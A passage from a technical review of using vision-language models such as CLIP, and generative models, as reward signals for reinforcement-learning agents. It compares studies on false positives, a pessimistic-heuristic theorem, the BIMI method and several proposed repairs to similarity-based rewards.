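|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
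| Similarity, one frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, several frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Novelty and similarity, one frame | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Novelty and similarity, several frames | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

In all three games, agents with a similarity reward did worse than those with a novelty bonus, and no better than those with no added reward. In Minigrid and *Crafter*, adding the similarity reward to the novelty bonus also removed much of the bonus's benefit. Maps of where agents received reward in *Montezuma's Revenge* show that they were rewarded even for falling off cliffs.

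The models looked much better on recorded expert play. When the *Crafter* models classified a recording as matching its instruction, they were correct about 98 percent of the time. But expert recordings leave out many of the situations a learning agent reaches.

Some of the shortfall comes from the instructions rather than the scores. The *Crafter* walkthrough gave a fixed sequence of steps and no advice for handling zombie attacks, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it held the agents back. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, even agents given simulated rewards that were always correct learned more slowly than agents with a novelty bonus. That game's walkthrough sent the agents down a ladder and along a conveyor belt, while the novelty-seeking agents discovered they could jump straight to a rope.

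### Are false positives worse than missed rewards?

Simulated rewards also let the researchers add errors deliberately. In this test, the agent had to cross three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Learning performance is the area under the curve of total reward during training, so it is higher when the agent learns faster.

| Added rewards | Learning performance | Success (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
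| Correct instruction rewards | 0.287 | 100 |
| Novelty | 0.550 | 100 |
| Novelty and correct instruction rewards | 0.608 | 100 |
| Novelty and instruction rewards, with small extra rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73.3 |
| Novelty and instruction rewards, given in any order | 0.051 | 16.7 |

Agents learned much more slowly with the extra rewards near each target than with novelty rewards alone. Ignoring the order of the instructions hurt learning even more. Agents kept heading for the door named in the last instruction, although they couldn't leave without a key.

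Huang and colleagues conclude that false positives are worse than false negatives (missed rewards for correct behaviour). As evidence, they use an agent that received only a novelty bonus, which they treat as missing every instruction reward. It still succeeded every time, but it had the novelty bonus to guide it. Without that bonus, removing every instruction reward reduced success from 100 percent to zero, so missed rewards can be just as serious when an agent has no other guidance.

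Another simulation either removed a given percentage of the correct rewards or placed small false rewards on the same percentage of the map. The false rewards did more harm, but the two changes aren't equivalent. The map has many more locations than the walkthrough has targets, so ten percent of the map may contain far more errors than ten percent of the targets.

### The theorem on overestimates

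Huang and colleagues also extend a 2021 theoretical result by Cheng and colleagues. They treat the added reward as a heuristic h, an estimate of how much reward the agent can still earn from each state. The difference between the best possible policy and the learned one then splits into two parts, one due to imperfect learning with the modified reward and the other due to errors in the heuristic.

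The second part has an upper limit that depends on two quantities. One is how far h underestimates the value of states along the best policy's path. The other is how far h overestimates the value of states that the learning agent visits. The overestimates disappear from the limit if the heuristic is pessimistic, which means that in every state s

max over actions of [r + γ × average h(next state)] ≥ h(s)

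Here r is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. In words, the estimate for a state must not exceed the value of the best next action, judged by the estimates for the states that action leads to.

Suppose an agent is two steps from a goal worth 1, with γ = 0.9, so the state's true value is 0.9. If h is 0.80 here and 0.95 one step closer, the condition holds, because 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 is more than 0.80. If a false positive raises the first estimate to 0.97, the condition fails, even though the other estimate is still too low, and the theorem no longer guarantees the tighter limit. Overestimates can also compound, because an agent drawn to overvalued states may find more of them nearby.

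The argument depends on the assumptions that definite states show when an instruction is complete and that similarity scores for past play can be converted into an estimate of future reward. The conversion is a weak point. The appendix defines the heuristic h as the true value multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, so taken literally, h could never overestimate the true value. The main text instead assumes that a false positive makes the goal seem closer than it is, which is plausible but doesn't follow from that definition.

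Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem concerns the worst case, so an agent without the guarantee won't necessarily learn more slowly in practice. A heuristic can also be pessimistic without being useful. In a task with no negative rewards, an estimate of zero everywhere is pessimistic but gives the agent no guidance.

### A smaller, rarer reward

Huang and colleagues designed BIMI (Binary Mutual Information) to reduce false positives. It replaces the continuous score with a single reward when the similarity passes a threshold, and the system then moves on to the next instruction. They set the threshold so that about 90 percent of correctly matched pairs of play and instructions pass.

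The payment also depends on how often the instruction passed the threshold in the previous round of training:

reward = max(1 if the score passes the threshold, otherwise 0, minus p; 0)

where p is the share of steps on which it passed. An instruction that passed on 2 percent of steps pays 0.98, while one that passed on 60 percent pays only 0.40. The reasoning is that a score that keeps signalling success is probably responding to something other than success.

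| Reward added to the game's own | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | *Crafter* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIMI, one frame | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BIMI, several frames | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Novelty and BIMI, one frame | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| Novelty and BIMI, several frames | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

In Minigrid, BIMI tripled the score of the single-frame model. It made little difference in *Montezuma's Revenge* unless the agent also had a novelty bonus, and it lowered scores in *Crafter*. Agents in *Crafter* have to drink and eat repeatedly to survive, and BIMI reduces the reward for anything that happens often.

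BIMI looks less effective when compared with the novelty bonus alone. Adding BIMI to that bonus greatly improved results in *Montezuma's Revenge* (from 0.174 to at least 0.267), but it barely helped in Minigrid, where the bonus alone scored 55.5, and made results in *Crafter* much worse.

These results are poor evidence for the caption hypothesis, because fine-tuning had already given the models descriptions of many separate steps. The fault is also too much credit for partial completion, rather than a score that stays flat until the task is done. In Huang and colleagues' example, an agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may earn a high score for picking up the tool. Some credit for that step is desirable in a dense reward, and Huang and colleagues accept that rewarding partly correct attempts can help exploration. The credit becomes a problem when it is so large or so frequent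 that the agent has no reason to continue.

### Mixed results with CLIP in 2026

Later experiments with unmodified CLIP had more varied results. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used CLIP's similarity score as the only reward on ten tasks, including three from Meta-World and four from Minecraft. They also measured how often CLIP correctly judged whether the second image in a pair was closer to the goal, using 50 pairs in which it was and 50 in which it was not. All figures in the table are percentages.

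| Task | Image pairs judged correctly | Success with CLIP reward | Success with sparse true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| Straighten a rope | 54 | 100 | 100 |
| Move a container of water | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| Push a ball into a goal | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| Sweep a cube into a hole | 47 | 67 | 100 |
| Open a drawer | 7 | 33 | 100 |
| Fight a spider (Minecraft) | 50 | 59 | 84 |
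| Milk a cow (Minecraft) | 62 | 37 | 37 |
| Shear a sheep (Minecraft) | 64 | 40 | 47 |
| Hunt a cow (Minecraft) | 59 | 2 | 15 |

Agents trained with CLIP rewards succeeded every time on the rope and ball tasks, although CLIP did little better than chance on the image pairs. This fits the idea that a score can be uninformative during a task and still be high at the end. A sparse true reward was also enough for both tasks, so the agents evidently needed no guidance along the way, only a score that favoured the finished state or something correlated with it.

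By the same reasoning, blind search was probably not the obstacle in the water and drawer tasks. A sparse reward solved both, so the CLIP score must usually have favoured some other behaviour. On the drawer task, CLIP got only 7 percent of the pairs right, while a random score would get about half. Its score therefore contained information about the drawer, but with the wrong sign, perhaps because the gripper hid the handle as it began to pull. *Reward-Zero*, by contrast, had found that a CLIP-based score rose steadily as a drawer opened, so the sign may depend on the scene or on how the score uses CLIP.

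One of the three drawer runs still succeeded, while none of Fu and colleagues' five runs on similarity alone did. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance, but Chen and colleagues' set-up was also easier. They started the gripper close to the object, centred the object in the picture and used prompts that describe end states, such as "The drawer is opened." They also reported the best policy saved during training, while Fu and colleagues reported the final one. An arm that learned to open the drawer but later in training settled on something else would count as a success by the first measure and a failure by the second.

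The Minecraft tasks provide a rough test of whether unfamiliar images caused the failures. MineCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on Minecraft videos, so the game's images should be familiar to it. Yet agents rewarded by MineCLIP did worse than agents rewarded by CLIP on three of the four tasks, with success rates of 11 percent against 59 for the spider, 31 against 37 for milking, and 20 against 40 for shearing. They did slightly better on hunting, at 9 percent against 2.

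This counts against a simple version of the domain-shift explanation, but the comparison has other differences. MineCLIP scores 16 frames at a time, and Chen and colleagues left out a training technique that MineCLIP's developers had used with it. They had also excluded RoboCLIP because it performed poorly in an earlier comparison in *RL-VLM-F*.

All the Minecraft policies used MineCLIP's image encoder to process what the agent saw, and agents trained with Chen and colleagues' own reward succeeded at milking 95 percent of the time. The image vectors must therefore have contained enough detail to choose actions, even though their similarity to the instruction was a poor reward. In this case, the problem seems to be the comparison with the instruction, or what that comparison was trained to measure, rather than the image vectors alone.

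### No progress in a world of coloured shapes

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP to reward agents in three Minigrid tasks that involve keys and locked doors. The agents made no progress on any of the tasks, even with goal-baseline regularization. The researchers suspect that CLIP reasons poorly about space and has trouble with Minigrid's abstract pictures, in which the agent is a red triangle and a door is a coloured outline.

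The prompts may have made training harder. One goal prompt described, in a single sentence, an agent that had picked up both keys, opened both doors and entered the final room. The baseline prompt described an agent that had not picked up any key or opened any door. CLIP models handle negation badly, so the two prompts may have had similar vectors, which would leave little difference between them for regularization to use.

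Two of the tasks were hard enough that agents with a curiosity bonus also learned nothing, so CLIP's failure on them is not specific to similarity rewards. Creus Castanver and colleagues also had GPT-4o write a short program for each task that checks the game's internal state and rewards a few milestones. In the simplest task, the program gives 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal, and it subtracts the 0.2 if the agent drops the key before opening the door. With rewards of this kind, agents using the same learning algorithm did solve all three tasks.

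## What attempted repairs show about the cause

The milestone programs that solved the Minigrid tasks used neither the picture nor the sentence, so their success doesn't show what was wrong with CLIP's score. Repairs that keep part of the original method are more informative. If a repair changes only one thing and the reward improves, that thing was probably at least part of the problem. The possible causes are what captions contain, the training objective, the use of a single frame, and pictures that don't look like photographs. But most repairs change two or three of these at once.

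### Scoring the change since the start

A cosine similarity with "open the microwave" depends heavily on whether the picture shows a microwave at all. ZeST, a CLIP-based reward from 2022, tries to isolate the part that concerns opening. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, give its formula as

r(t) = (v(t) − v(0)) · (x − x₀)

Here v(t) is CLIP's vector for the picture at step t, and v(0) is its vector for the first picture. The instruction has the vector x, and x₀ is the vector of an instruction for the opposite action, such as "close the microwave". Multiplying out gives

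r(t) = v(t) · (x − x₀) − v(0) · (x − x₀)

The last term is the same at every step, so subtracting the first picture shifts the whole reward curve up or down without changing its shape. Only subtracting the opposite instruction can make the curve follow progress better, because it cancels what the two instructions share. In the invented example of cutting an apple, with "whole apple" in place of the opposite instruction, ZeST would score the three frames 0, 0.140 and 0.224, a rise at each step, whereas the plain cosine fell before it rose.

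If the shared words were CLIP's main problem, ZeST should rise steadily along a successful attempt. Adeniji and colleagues plotted it for expert episodes of simulated robot-arm tasks, alongside scores from two models trained on videos. All three curves were very noisy, and they doubted that an agent could learn a stable solution from any of them. Cancelling the shared words was evidently not enough in these scenes, though ZeST may still have improved on the plain cosine, which the plots don't include.

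Adeniji and colleagues used such scores only for pretraining, in which agents practised with many different instructions before learning each real task from a hand-written reward. The pretraining reward was weighted 90 percent toward a novelty bonus and 10 percent toward the language score, which usually came from R3M, one of the two video models. ZeST also worked reasonably well for pretraining on the one task they tried it on, picking up a cup.

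That success is weak evidence that the scores measure progress. In one control, the researchers pretrained agents on lines from Shakespeare instead of relevant instructions. Without the novelty bonus, these agents later learned to pick up the cup about as well as agents pretrained on the relevant instructions. With the bonus, they did much worse, so the wording mattered in that setting.

In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang and colleagues instead subtract 0.3 times the current picture's similarity to the first one, which does change the shape of the curve. They tested the score on four frames from each of six successful simulated episodes, taken at 0, 33, 66 and 100 percent completion. The score rose at 13 of the 18 steps between stages. It was higher at the end than at the start in all six episodes, but it rose at every step in only two.

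The penalty alone could produce much of this. The first frame's similarity to itself is 1. If the last frame's similarity to the first is 0.9, the smaller penalty adds 0.03 to the score whatever the sentence is, and the similarity to the sentence would have to fall by more than 0.043 to outweigh that gain. If the penalty always made the first frame score lowest and the other three frames came in random order, the score would rise, on average, at 12 of the 18 steps and throughout one of the six episodes. It would also end higher than it started in every episode. The actual results were barely better, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the score without the penalty.

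The rises did follow a pattern, though, since the score tracked large visible changes better than small ones. In the peg-insertion task, the peg was about 7 pixels across in the 224-by-224-pixel picture that CLIP receives. The encoder divides the picture into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, so the whole peg fitted inside one square. This suggests another possible cause, low resolution, which better captions would not fix.

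Zhang and colleagues added their reward to a hand-written dense reward when training a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a target. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often than with the hand-written reward alone. The comparison covers one task and has no version with an ordinary CLIP score, so it can't show whether the penalty helped.

It is also unclear how much the completion bonus contributed. The bonus grows as the score approaches a threshold, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.7 by default. But a picture that matched the sentence perfectly and had zero similarity to the first frame would score exactly 0.7. Real scores would be far lower, so at that setting the bonus would be close to zero throughout.

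### Captions written on demand

If the trouble is that web captions leave out intermediate stages, one remedy is to have a generative model write a new caption for every frame. *Reward-Zero* tests this with a small, 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, which described each frame, and a second model, which measured how close the description was to the goal sentence. With the best two prompts, this method got 12 of the 18 steps right, one fewer than CLIP, and took about 400 times as long per frame.

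The descriptions did mention intermediate stages, but not reliably. The model described a peg as "partially inserted" when it was still lying on the table. A stricter prompt limited the model to listing actions it could see were complete, and required it to write "No actions completed" if it was unsure. The model wrote that for every frame and got none of the 18 steps right.

Some information was also lost after captioning, because the second model gave similar vectors to descriptions with different meanings. The test therefore changes both the captions and how the system compares them with the goal. It does show that having words for intermediate stages is not enough if the model applies them to the wrong pictures. A current model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

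### A sentence for each stage

A gripper holding a handle is a visible state that a caption can describe, like an open door. If CLIP recognizes such states, then a sentence describing one stage of a task should score highest when the robot reaches that stage. A reward that moves from one stage's sentence to the next should therefore climb in steps. Two methods from 2026 divide tasks into stages this way, but neither shows plain CLIP scores climbing in steps.

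In *MARVL*, Zhou and colleagues give each stage a sentence and also a target picture. They draw a line from the vector of the stage's first picture to that of its target, and measure how far along it the current picture lies:

c = (v(t) − v(start)) · d / ‖d‖², where d = v(target) − v(start)

This is 0 at the start of the stage and 1 at the target. As in goal-baseline regularization, a setting determines how strongly the method suppresses everything off the line. At full strength, the current picture affects the reward only through c. The sentence still determines whether the reward rises as c grows, but only the comparison between pictures distinguishes one frame from another.

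Zhou and colleagues found that the raw CLIP score fluctuated over the course of expert attempts, while the projected score rose steadily. This improvement fits the earlier finding that LIV tracked progress toward a picture much better than progress toward a sentence, but it doesn't show that CLIP encoded the meaning of the sentences describing the stages.

Agents trained without the stages reached the same final success rate but learned more slowly. This difference in speed can't be attributed to the new sentences, because removing the stages also removed their target pictures. In a variant, one AI model wrote the stage sentences and another edited images to create the targets. On the button-pressing task, agents learned faster with these generated targets than with targets taken from the simulator. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the generated pictures matched the sentences better because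 the model had made them from those sentences.

A more revealing ablation removed the fine-tuning of the image encoder. Before using CLIP, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it on 500 simulator images showing the same scenes from several camera angles, which trained it to separate a scene's contents from the camera's position. Each image was paired with the instruction for its task, and the images came from random movements, so the fine-tuning added no descriptions of stages. Agents consistently did worse without the fine-tuning. They also did much worse in a second simulator with a different robot, which was not in the fine-tuning images.

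The reward therefore improved without better captions. The most likely reasons are that the encoder became less sensitive to the camera angle and more familiar with simulated scenes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that poor "structural alignment" hurt earlier rewards more than a lack of semantic knowledge did. That is plausible for their tasks, but they did not try adding captions that describe stages, which might also have helped.

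The other method does produce a curve with steps. In *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated household robots. A language model divides each task into subgoals, and Amazon's Nova Pro, a generative model, estimates the robot's progress from the two latest pictures. In one example, the estimate jumps when the robot first sees a clock, when it stands in front of the clock, and when it picks the clock up.

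However, the steps appear only after processing. Nova Pro's raw estimates were noisy, so the method discards any estimate far above its neighbours and then keeps the highest value so far. A running maximum always rises in steps, and even a series of 20 random numbers reaches a new high between three and four times on average. The jumps are evidence only because they coincided with visible events, and that comes from a single example.

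Yong and colleagues also report no relation between CLIP's scores and progress. In their example, a robot searches for a laptop that is out of sight at first. Until the laptop comes into view, a single picture can't show how close the robot is to finding it, so this failure isn't evidence that captions are the cause.

The researchers used the progress estimates only briefly, to give the agent an initial sense of which situations were promising. The table shows the success rate with and without this step. It also shows the effect of rewarding the agent for confidence in its own choice of action, a reward that uses no captions or subgoals.

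| Task | Sparse reward only | Plus progress estimates | Plus confidence reward | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch an object | 65.2 | 68.0 | 69.2 | 70.7 |
| Find an object | 85.0 | 87.1 | 86.7 | 87.6 |
| Find an object by its use | 79.7 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 90.1 |

The progress estimates helped about as much as the confidence reward. No version used Nova Pro to estimate progress toward the overall goal without subgoals, so the subgoals' contribution is unknown.

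### Training on the order of frames

CLIP's loss has no term that favours later frames over earlier ones. In *LIV*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) added one and trained from CLIP's weights on about 90,000 clips of people working in kitchens, each paired with a short text. The new term compares images with images, and it falls when each frame is more similar to the clip's last frame than the previous frame was. The other term is CLIP's usual contrastive loss, applied to the last frame and the text.

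LIV therefore learns the order of events only by comparing pictures. Its text is paired only with the last frame, so its language training has the gap that the caption hypothesis describes. Ma and colleagues expect progress to carry over to sentences anyway, because the contrastive loss gives a sentence and its final picture similar vectors. That may fail on an unfamiliar robot, where the two may not match well. This could explain why LIV followed progress toward pictures but not toward sentences, although domain shift would produce the same result.

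Ma and colleagues also derived a version that applies the ordering loss directly to sentences. They proved that CLIP's objective is a special case of this loss, apart from a constant, in which every video consists of one repeated frame.

Ma and colleagues' comparison of CLIP's and LIV's training objectives comes close to isolating the objective's effect. They fine-tuned CLIP on robot demonstrations with each loss, using the same starting weights, videos and captions. CLIP's loss used only the last frame of each video, while LIV's also used the earlier ones. They report that LIV's loss was far more effective, which supports the view that the training objective is part of the problem. But they judged the fine-tuned models mainly by how well robots could imitate demonstrations using the image vectors, which does not test the reward curve.

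LIV has not been clearly better than CLIP as a reward. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, agents did worse on average with LIV's score than with CLIP's. Ziakas and Russo provide better evidence that training on time order helps. They trained a small single-frame network on CLIP's frozen vectors, and it tracked progress better than cosine similarity did.

R3M, the model that Adeniji and colleagues preferred, also learned from the order of frames. Its developers trained it on first-person videos to give later frames higher scores and to score the correct description above incorrect ones. Adeniji and colleagues found that its scores tracked expert progress better than ZeST's did, though they were still noisy. R3M differs from CLIP in its training data and objective, and it also receives the first frame along with the current one and computes its score with a trained network instead of cosine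 similarity, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

Reward models from 2025 and 2026 change even more. They usually start from a generative model and learn from robot videos with progress labels. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes several, including VLAC and Robometer. VLAC learns to predict from before and after pictures whether the robot advanced or slipped back. Robometer learns from progress labels, success labels and comparisons between whole attempts. These models keep little of the original similarity method, so they are hardly repairs to it.

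Developers mostly compare generative reward models with other generative models, so their gains over plain CLIP are unknown. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 models on videos of robot attempts. Each model graded how much of the task was complete at the end, from 1 to 5. The table gives the average error.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B, trained for this task | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
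| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.902 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, trained on robot data | 0.906 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.943 |

The specially trained model came first, but GPT-5 mini was close behind without that training. Google's robotics model did no better than the company's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training on robot data evidently doesn't guarantee good judgments of progress.

*Large Reward Models* (2026) reports that special training to judge whether a task was complete barely changed Qwen3-VL's accuracy, which rose from 69.23 to 69.38 percent. The paper attributes the small gain to the original model already being good at recognizing goals. That would fit the claim that end states are easier to recognize than the stages before them. But both versions were wrong about 31 percent of the time, so the training may instead have failed to teach the model what it lacked.

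Some of the apparent gains from time-order training may also come from counting frames. *ProcVLM* (2026) describes a test that makes this harder by giving each model at most 16 frames, covering about one second, and treating each clip separately, in no particular order. The model then can't tell from the length of the video how far along the attempt is.

### Asking which of two pictures is closer to the goal

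Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, replaced the similarity score with a question. As the agent trains, their system picks pairs of pictures from its attempts and asks a generative model which one better achieves the goal. The model first describes and compares the pictures, then gives its answer. If it sees no difference, the system discards the pair. The answers train a small network that assigns each picture a reward r, using the standard formula

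P(second picture is better) = e^r₂ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If two pictures have rewards of 0.2 and 1.2, for instance, the formula gives the second a 73 percent chance of being better. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the model's answers. The agent then learns from the small network, which is much faster than querying the generative model at every step.

Wang and colleagues tested seven tasks, with five runs each. Similarity rewards from CLIP and from BLIP-2, a newer image-text model, solved only the easiest task, balancing a pole. The text version of RoboCLIP did poorly on all three Meta-World tasks they tried it on. *RL-VLM-F* beat all of these rewards on every task. On six of the seven, it did at least as well as a version that used correct answers from the simulator.

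In the Meta-World tasks, Wang and colleagues made the robot invisible in the images for every method except RoboCLIP. CLIP therefore couldn't reward an arm for hovering in a particular place, and the gripper couldn't hide the drawer handle. CLIP still performed poorly, so neither problem explains its failures. The change also makes the comparison with RoboCLIP less fair, since RoboCLIP's videos included the robot.

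The use of a single frame cannot explain CLIP's failures here either. The network in *RL-VLM-F* also receives one picture at a time, yet agents learned the tasks from its reward, so single pictures must have contained enough information about these tasks. This may not be true of running, or of folding and unfolding a shirt.

The most useful control used the same generative model but asked it to score each picture from 0 to 1, where 1 meant the goal was perfectly achieved. Agents did worse with these scores on every task. For opening a drawer, the model gave nearly every picture a 0 during training, so the reward network learned to output 0 throughout. A reward can therefore be flat even without a contrastive model or a cosine. The same model gave useful answers when asked which picture was better, so it had at least some of the information needed to judge progress.

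Comparing pairs of pictures still produced a noisy reward, with many dips along expert attempts. The model's answers were more accurate when the two pictures differed more in progress. The reward was highest where progress was greatest in every task that Wang and colleagues plotted, except sweeping a cube into a hole. Agents learned all of these tasks anyway, including sweeping, so a noisy reward curve doesn't necessarily prevent learning.

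A later rerun makes *RL-VLM-F*'s advantage over CLIP less certain. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the three Meta-World tasks using Wang and colleagues' code. CLIP and RoboCLIP did better than Wang and colleagues had reported, while *RL-VLM-F* did worse at pushing a ball into a goal. Luu and colleagues don't explain the differences. They describe the similarity scores as useful but unreliable, because the agents' success rates kept fluctuating during training. Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments, in which CLIP rewards solved the ball and rope tasks in every run, also suggest that the original comparison understated CLIP's performance.

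Luu and colleagues' own method, ERL-VLM, uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate each picture or short clip separately, for example as bad, average or good. It outperformed the other rewards derived from image-text models on most tasks. It also outperformed a sparse true reward at picking up and placing objects in a simulated kitchen, which suggests that the middle rating gave agents useful credit for partial progress.

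The number of rating levels limited how finely the method could measure progress. Two levels worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, and three for opening a drawer. Luu and colleagues suggest this is because a puck is either in the hole or not, while a drawer can be partly open. Four levels made results worse on both tasks, probably because Gemini's ratings became less consistent. Gemini could apparently recognize a partly open drawer, but not reliably distinguish several degrees of openness.

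### Judging a whole video

A model that receives a whole video can estimate progress by comparing frames, but it can also do so from their order alone. In the 2024 paper that introduced VOC, Ma and colleagues first gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the frames in their original order and asked for a completion percentage for each. The estimates rose steadily whether the robot succeeded or failed. The researchers suspect that models learn to rely on chronology because their training videos are in order.

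Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), therefore shuffles the frames. It identifies the first frame for the model, because many videos would look just as plausible in reverse, and the model estimates how complete the task is in each of the others. With shuffled frames, successful attempts had clearly higher VOCs than failed ones. Classifying attempts as successful if their VOC was above 0.5 was correct 71 percent of the time on six simulated tasks, compared with 62 percent when the model classified them directly.

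GVL also improved when Ma and colleagues added an example to the prompt. On 250 difficult tasks for a two-armed robot, the median VOC rose from 0.12 without examples to 0.37 when the prompt included another demonstration of the same task, with its frames shuffled and labelled with the correct percentages. Videos of people doing the task helped too. The model's weights stayed the same, so much of the difficulty must have come from working out what progress looks like in a particular task, rather than from the captions used to train the model.

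A model that can put frames in order may still fail to recognize success. When Tan and colleagues used GVL to judge the outcomes of 180 robot attempts, it was correct for only 67, or 37.2 percent. Their own model, trained on labelled stages, did better. GVL may have scored lower here than in Ma and colleagues' test because the tasks differed and each group turned GVL's estimates into a verdict differently.

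GVL works much better with Gemini than with open-weight models. *TOPReward* (2026) questions whether this means that the open-weight models understand videos less well, because GVL also requires a model to write a long list of consistent numbers. *TOPReward* instead shows the model the video up to a given moment and uses the model's internal probabilities to measure whether the instruction has been carried out, so the model doesn't have to write any numbers. But the frames are in order again, and the video gets longer as the attempt proceeds, so the score could rise with length alone.

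In their November 2026 benchmark, Liang and colleagues warned models in the prompt that a video may end in failure and that elapsed time and movement do not prove completion. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest VOC of the general-purpose models, and GPT-6 Luna had the lowest. Because the frames were in order, agreement on endings is a better guide than VOC. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did much better on that measure than the smaller specialized models. Current general-purpose models can therefore judge partial completion reasonably well, though far from perfectly. They differ from CLIP in size, data, objective and input, so their success doesn't show which of CLIP's limitations mattered most.

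### Comparisons that change the fewest things

The table lists the repairs that come closest to controlled experiments.

| Comparison | Kept the same | Changed | Explanation supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning CLIP with LIV's loss instead of its own | Starting weights, videos, captions | Training objective | Training objective |
| *MARVL* with and without a fine-tuned image encoder | Stage sentences and target pictures | Image encoder | Unfamiliar scenes and camera angles |
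| *RL-VLM-F* with comparisons instead of scores | Generative model | Question, and how the reward network learns | How the system obtains a judgment |
| GVL with and without an example | Model weights, videos to judge | Examples in the prompt | Missing context |

All four repairs improved results without adding descriptions of intermediate stages to the training captions, so the captions can't be the only limitation. They may still be one of several, because better training or a better question could partly make up for information the captions lack.

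Whether the single-frame explanation holds depends on the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro couldn't judge progress from isolated frames, yet *RL-VLM-F* trained successful agents with a reward based on one picture at a time. Its reward network had learned from many comparisons within the same task, which gave it a standard for judging a new picture. An isolated frame may be hard to score mainly because the model has nothing to compare it with.

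None of these repairs directly tests the caption hypothesis. Researchers could test it by fine-tuning two copies of CLIP on the same pictures of doors, drawers and boxes at different stages of opening. One copy's captions would describe the stage, such as "a half-open drawer". The other's would be equally specific about something irrelevant, such as "a drawer seen from the left", because more specific captions might help regardless of what they describe. Both copies would then score videos of objects absent from the fine-tuning data. If only the first copy's scores rose with progress, the difference in captions would be the most likely reason.

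The nearest existing result is for a generative model. Ukai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on descriptions of object states, but its score on *STATUS Bench* barely improved.
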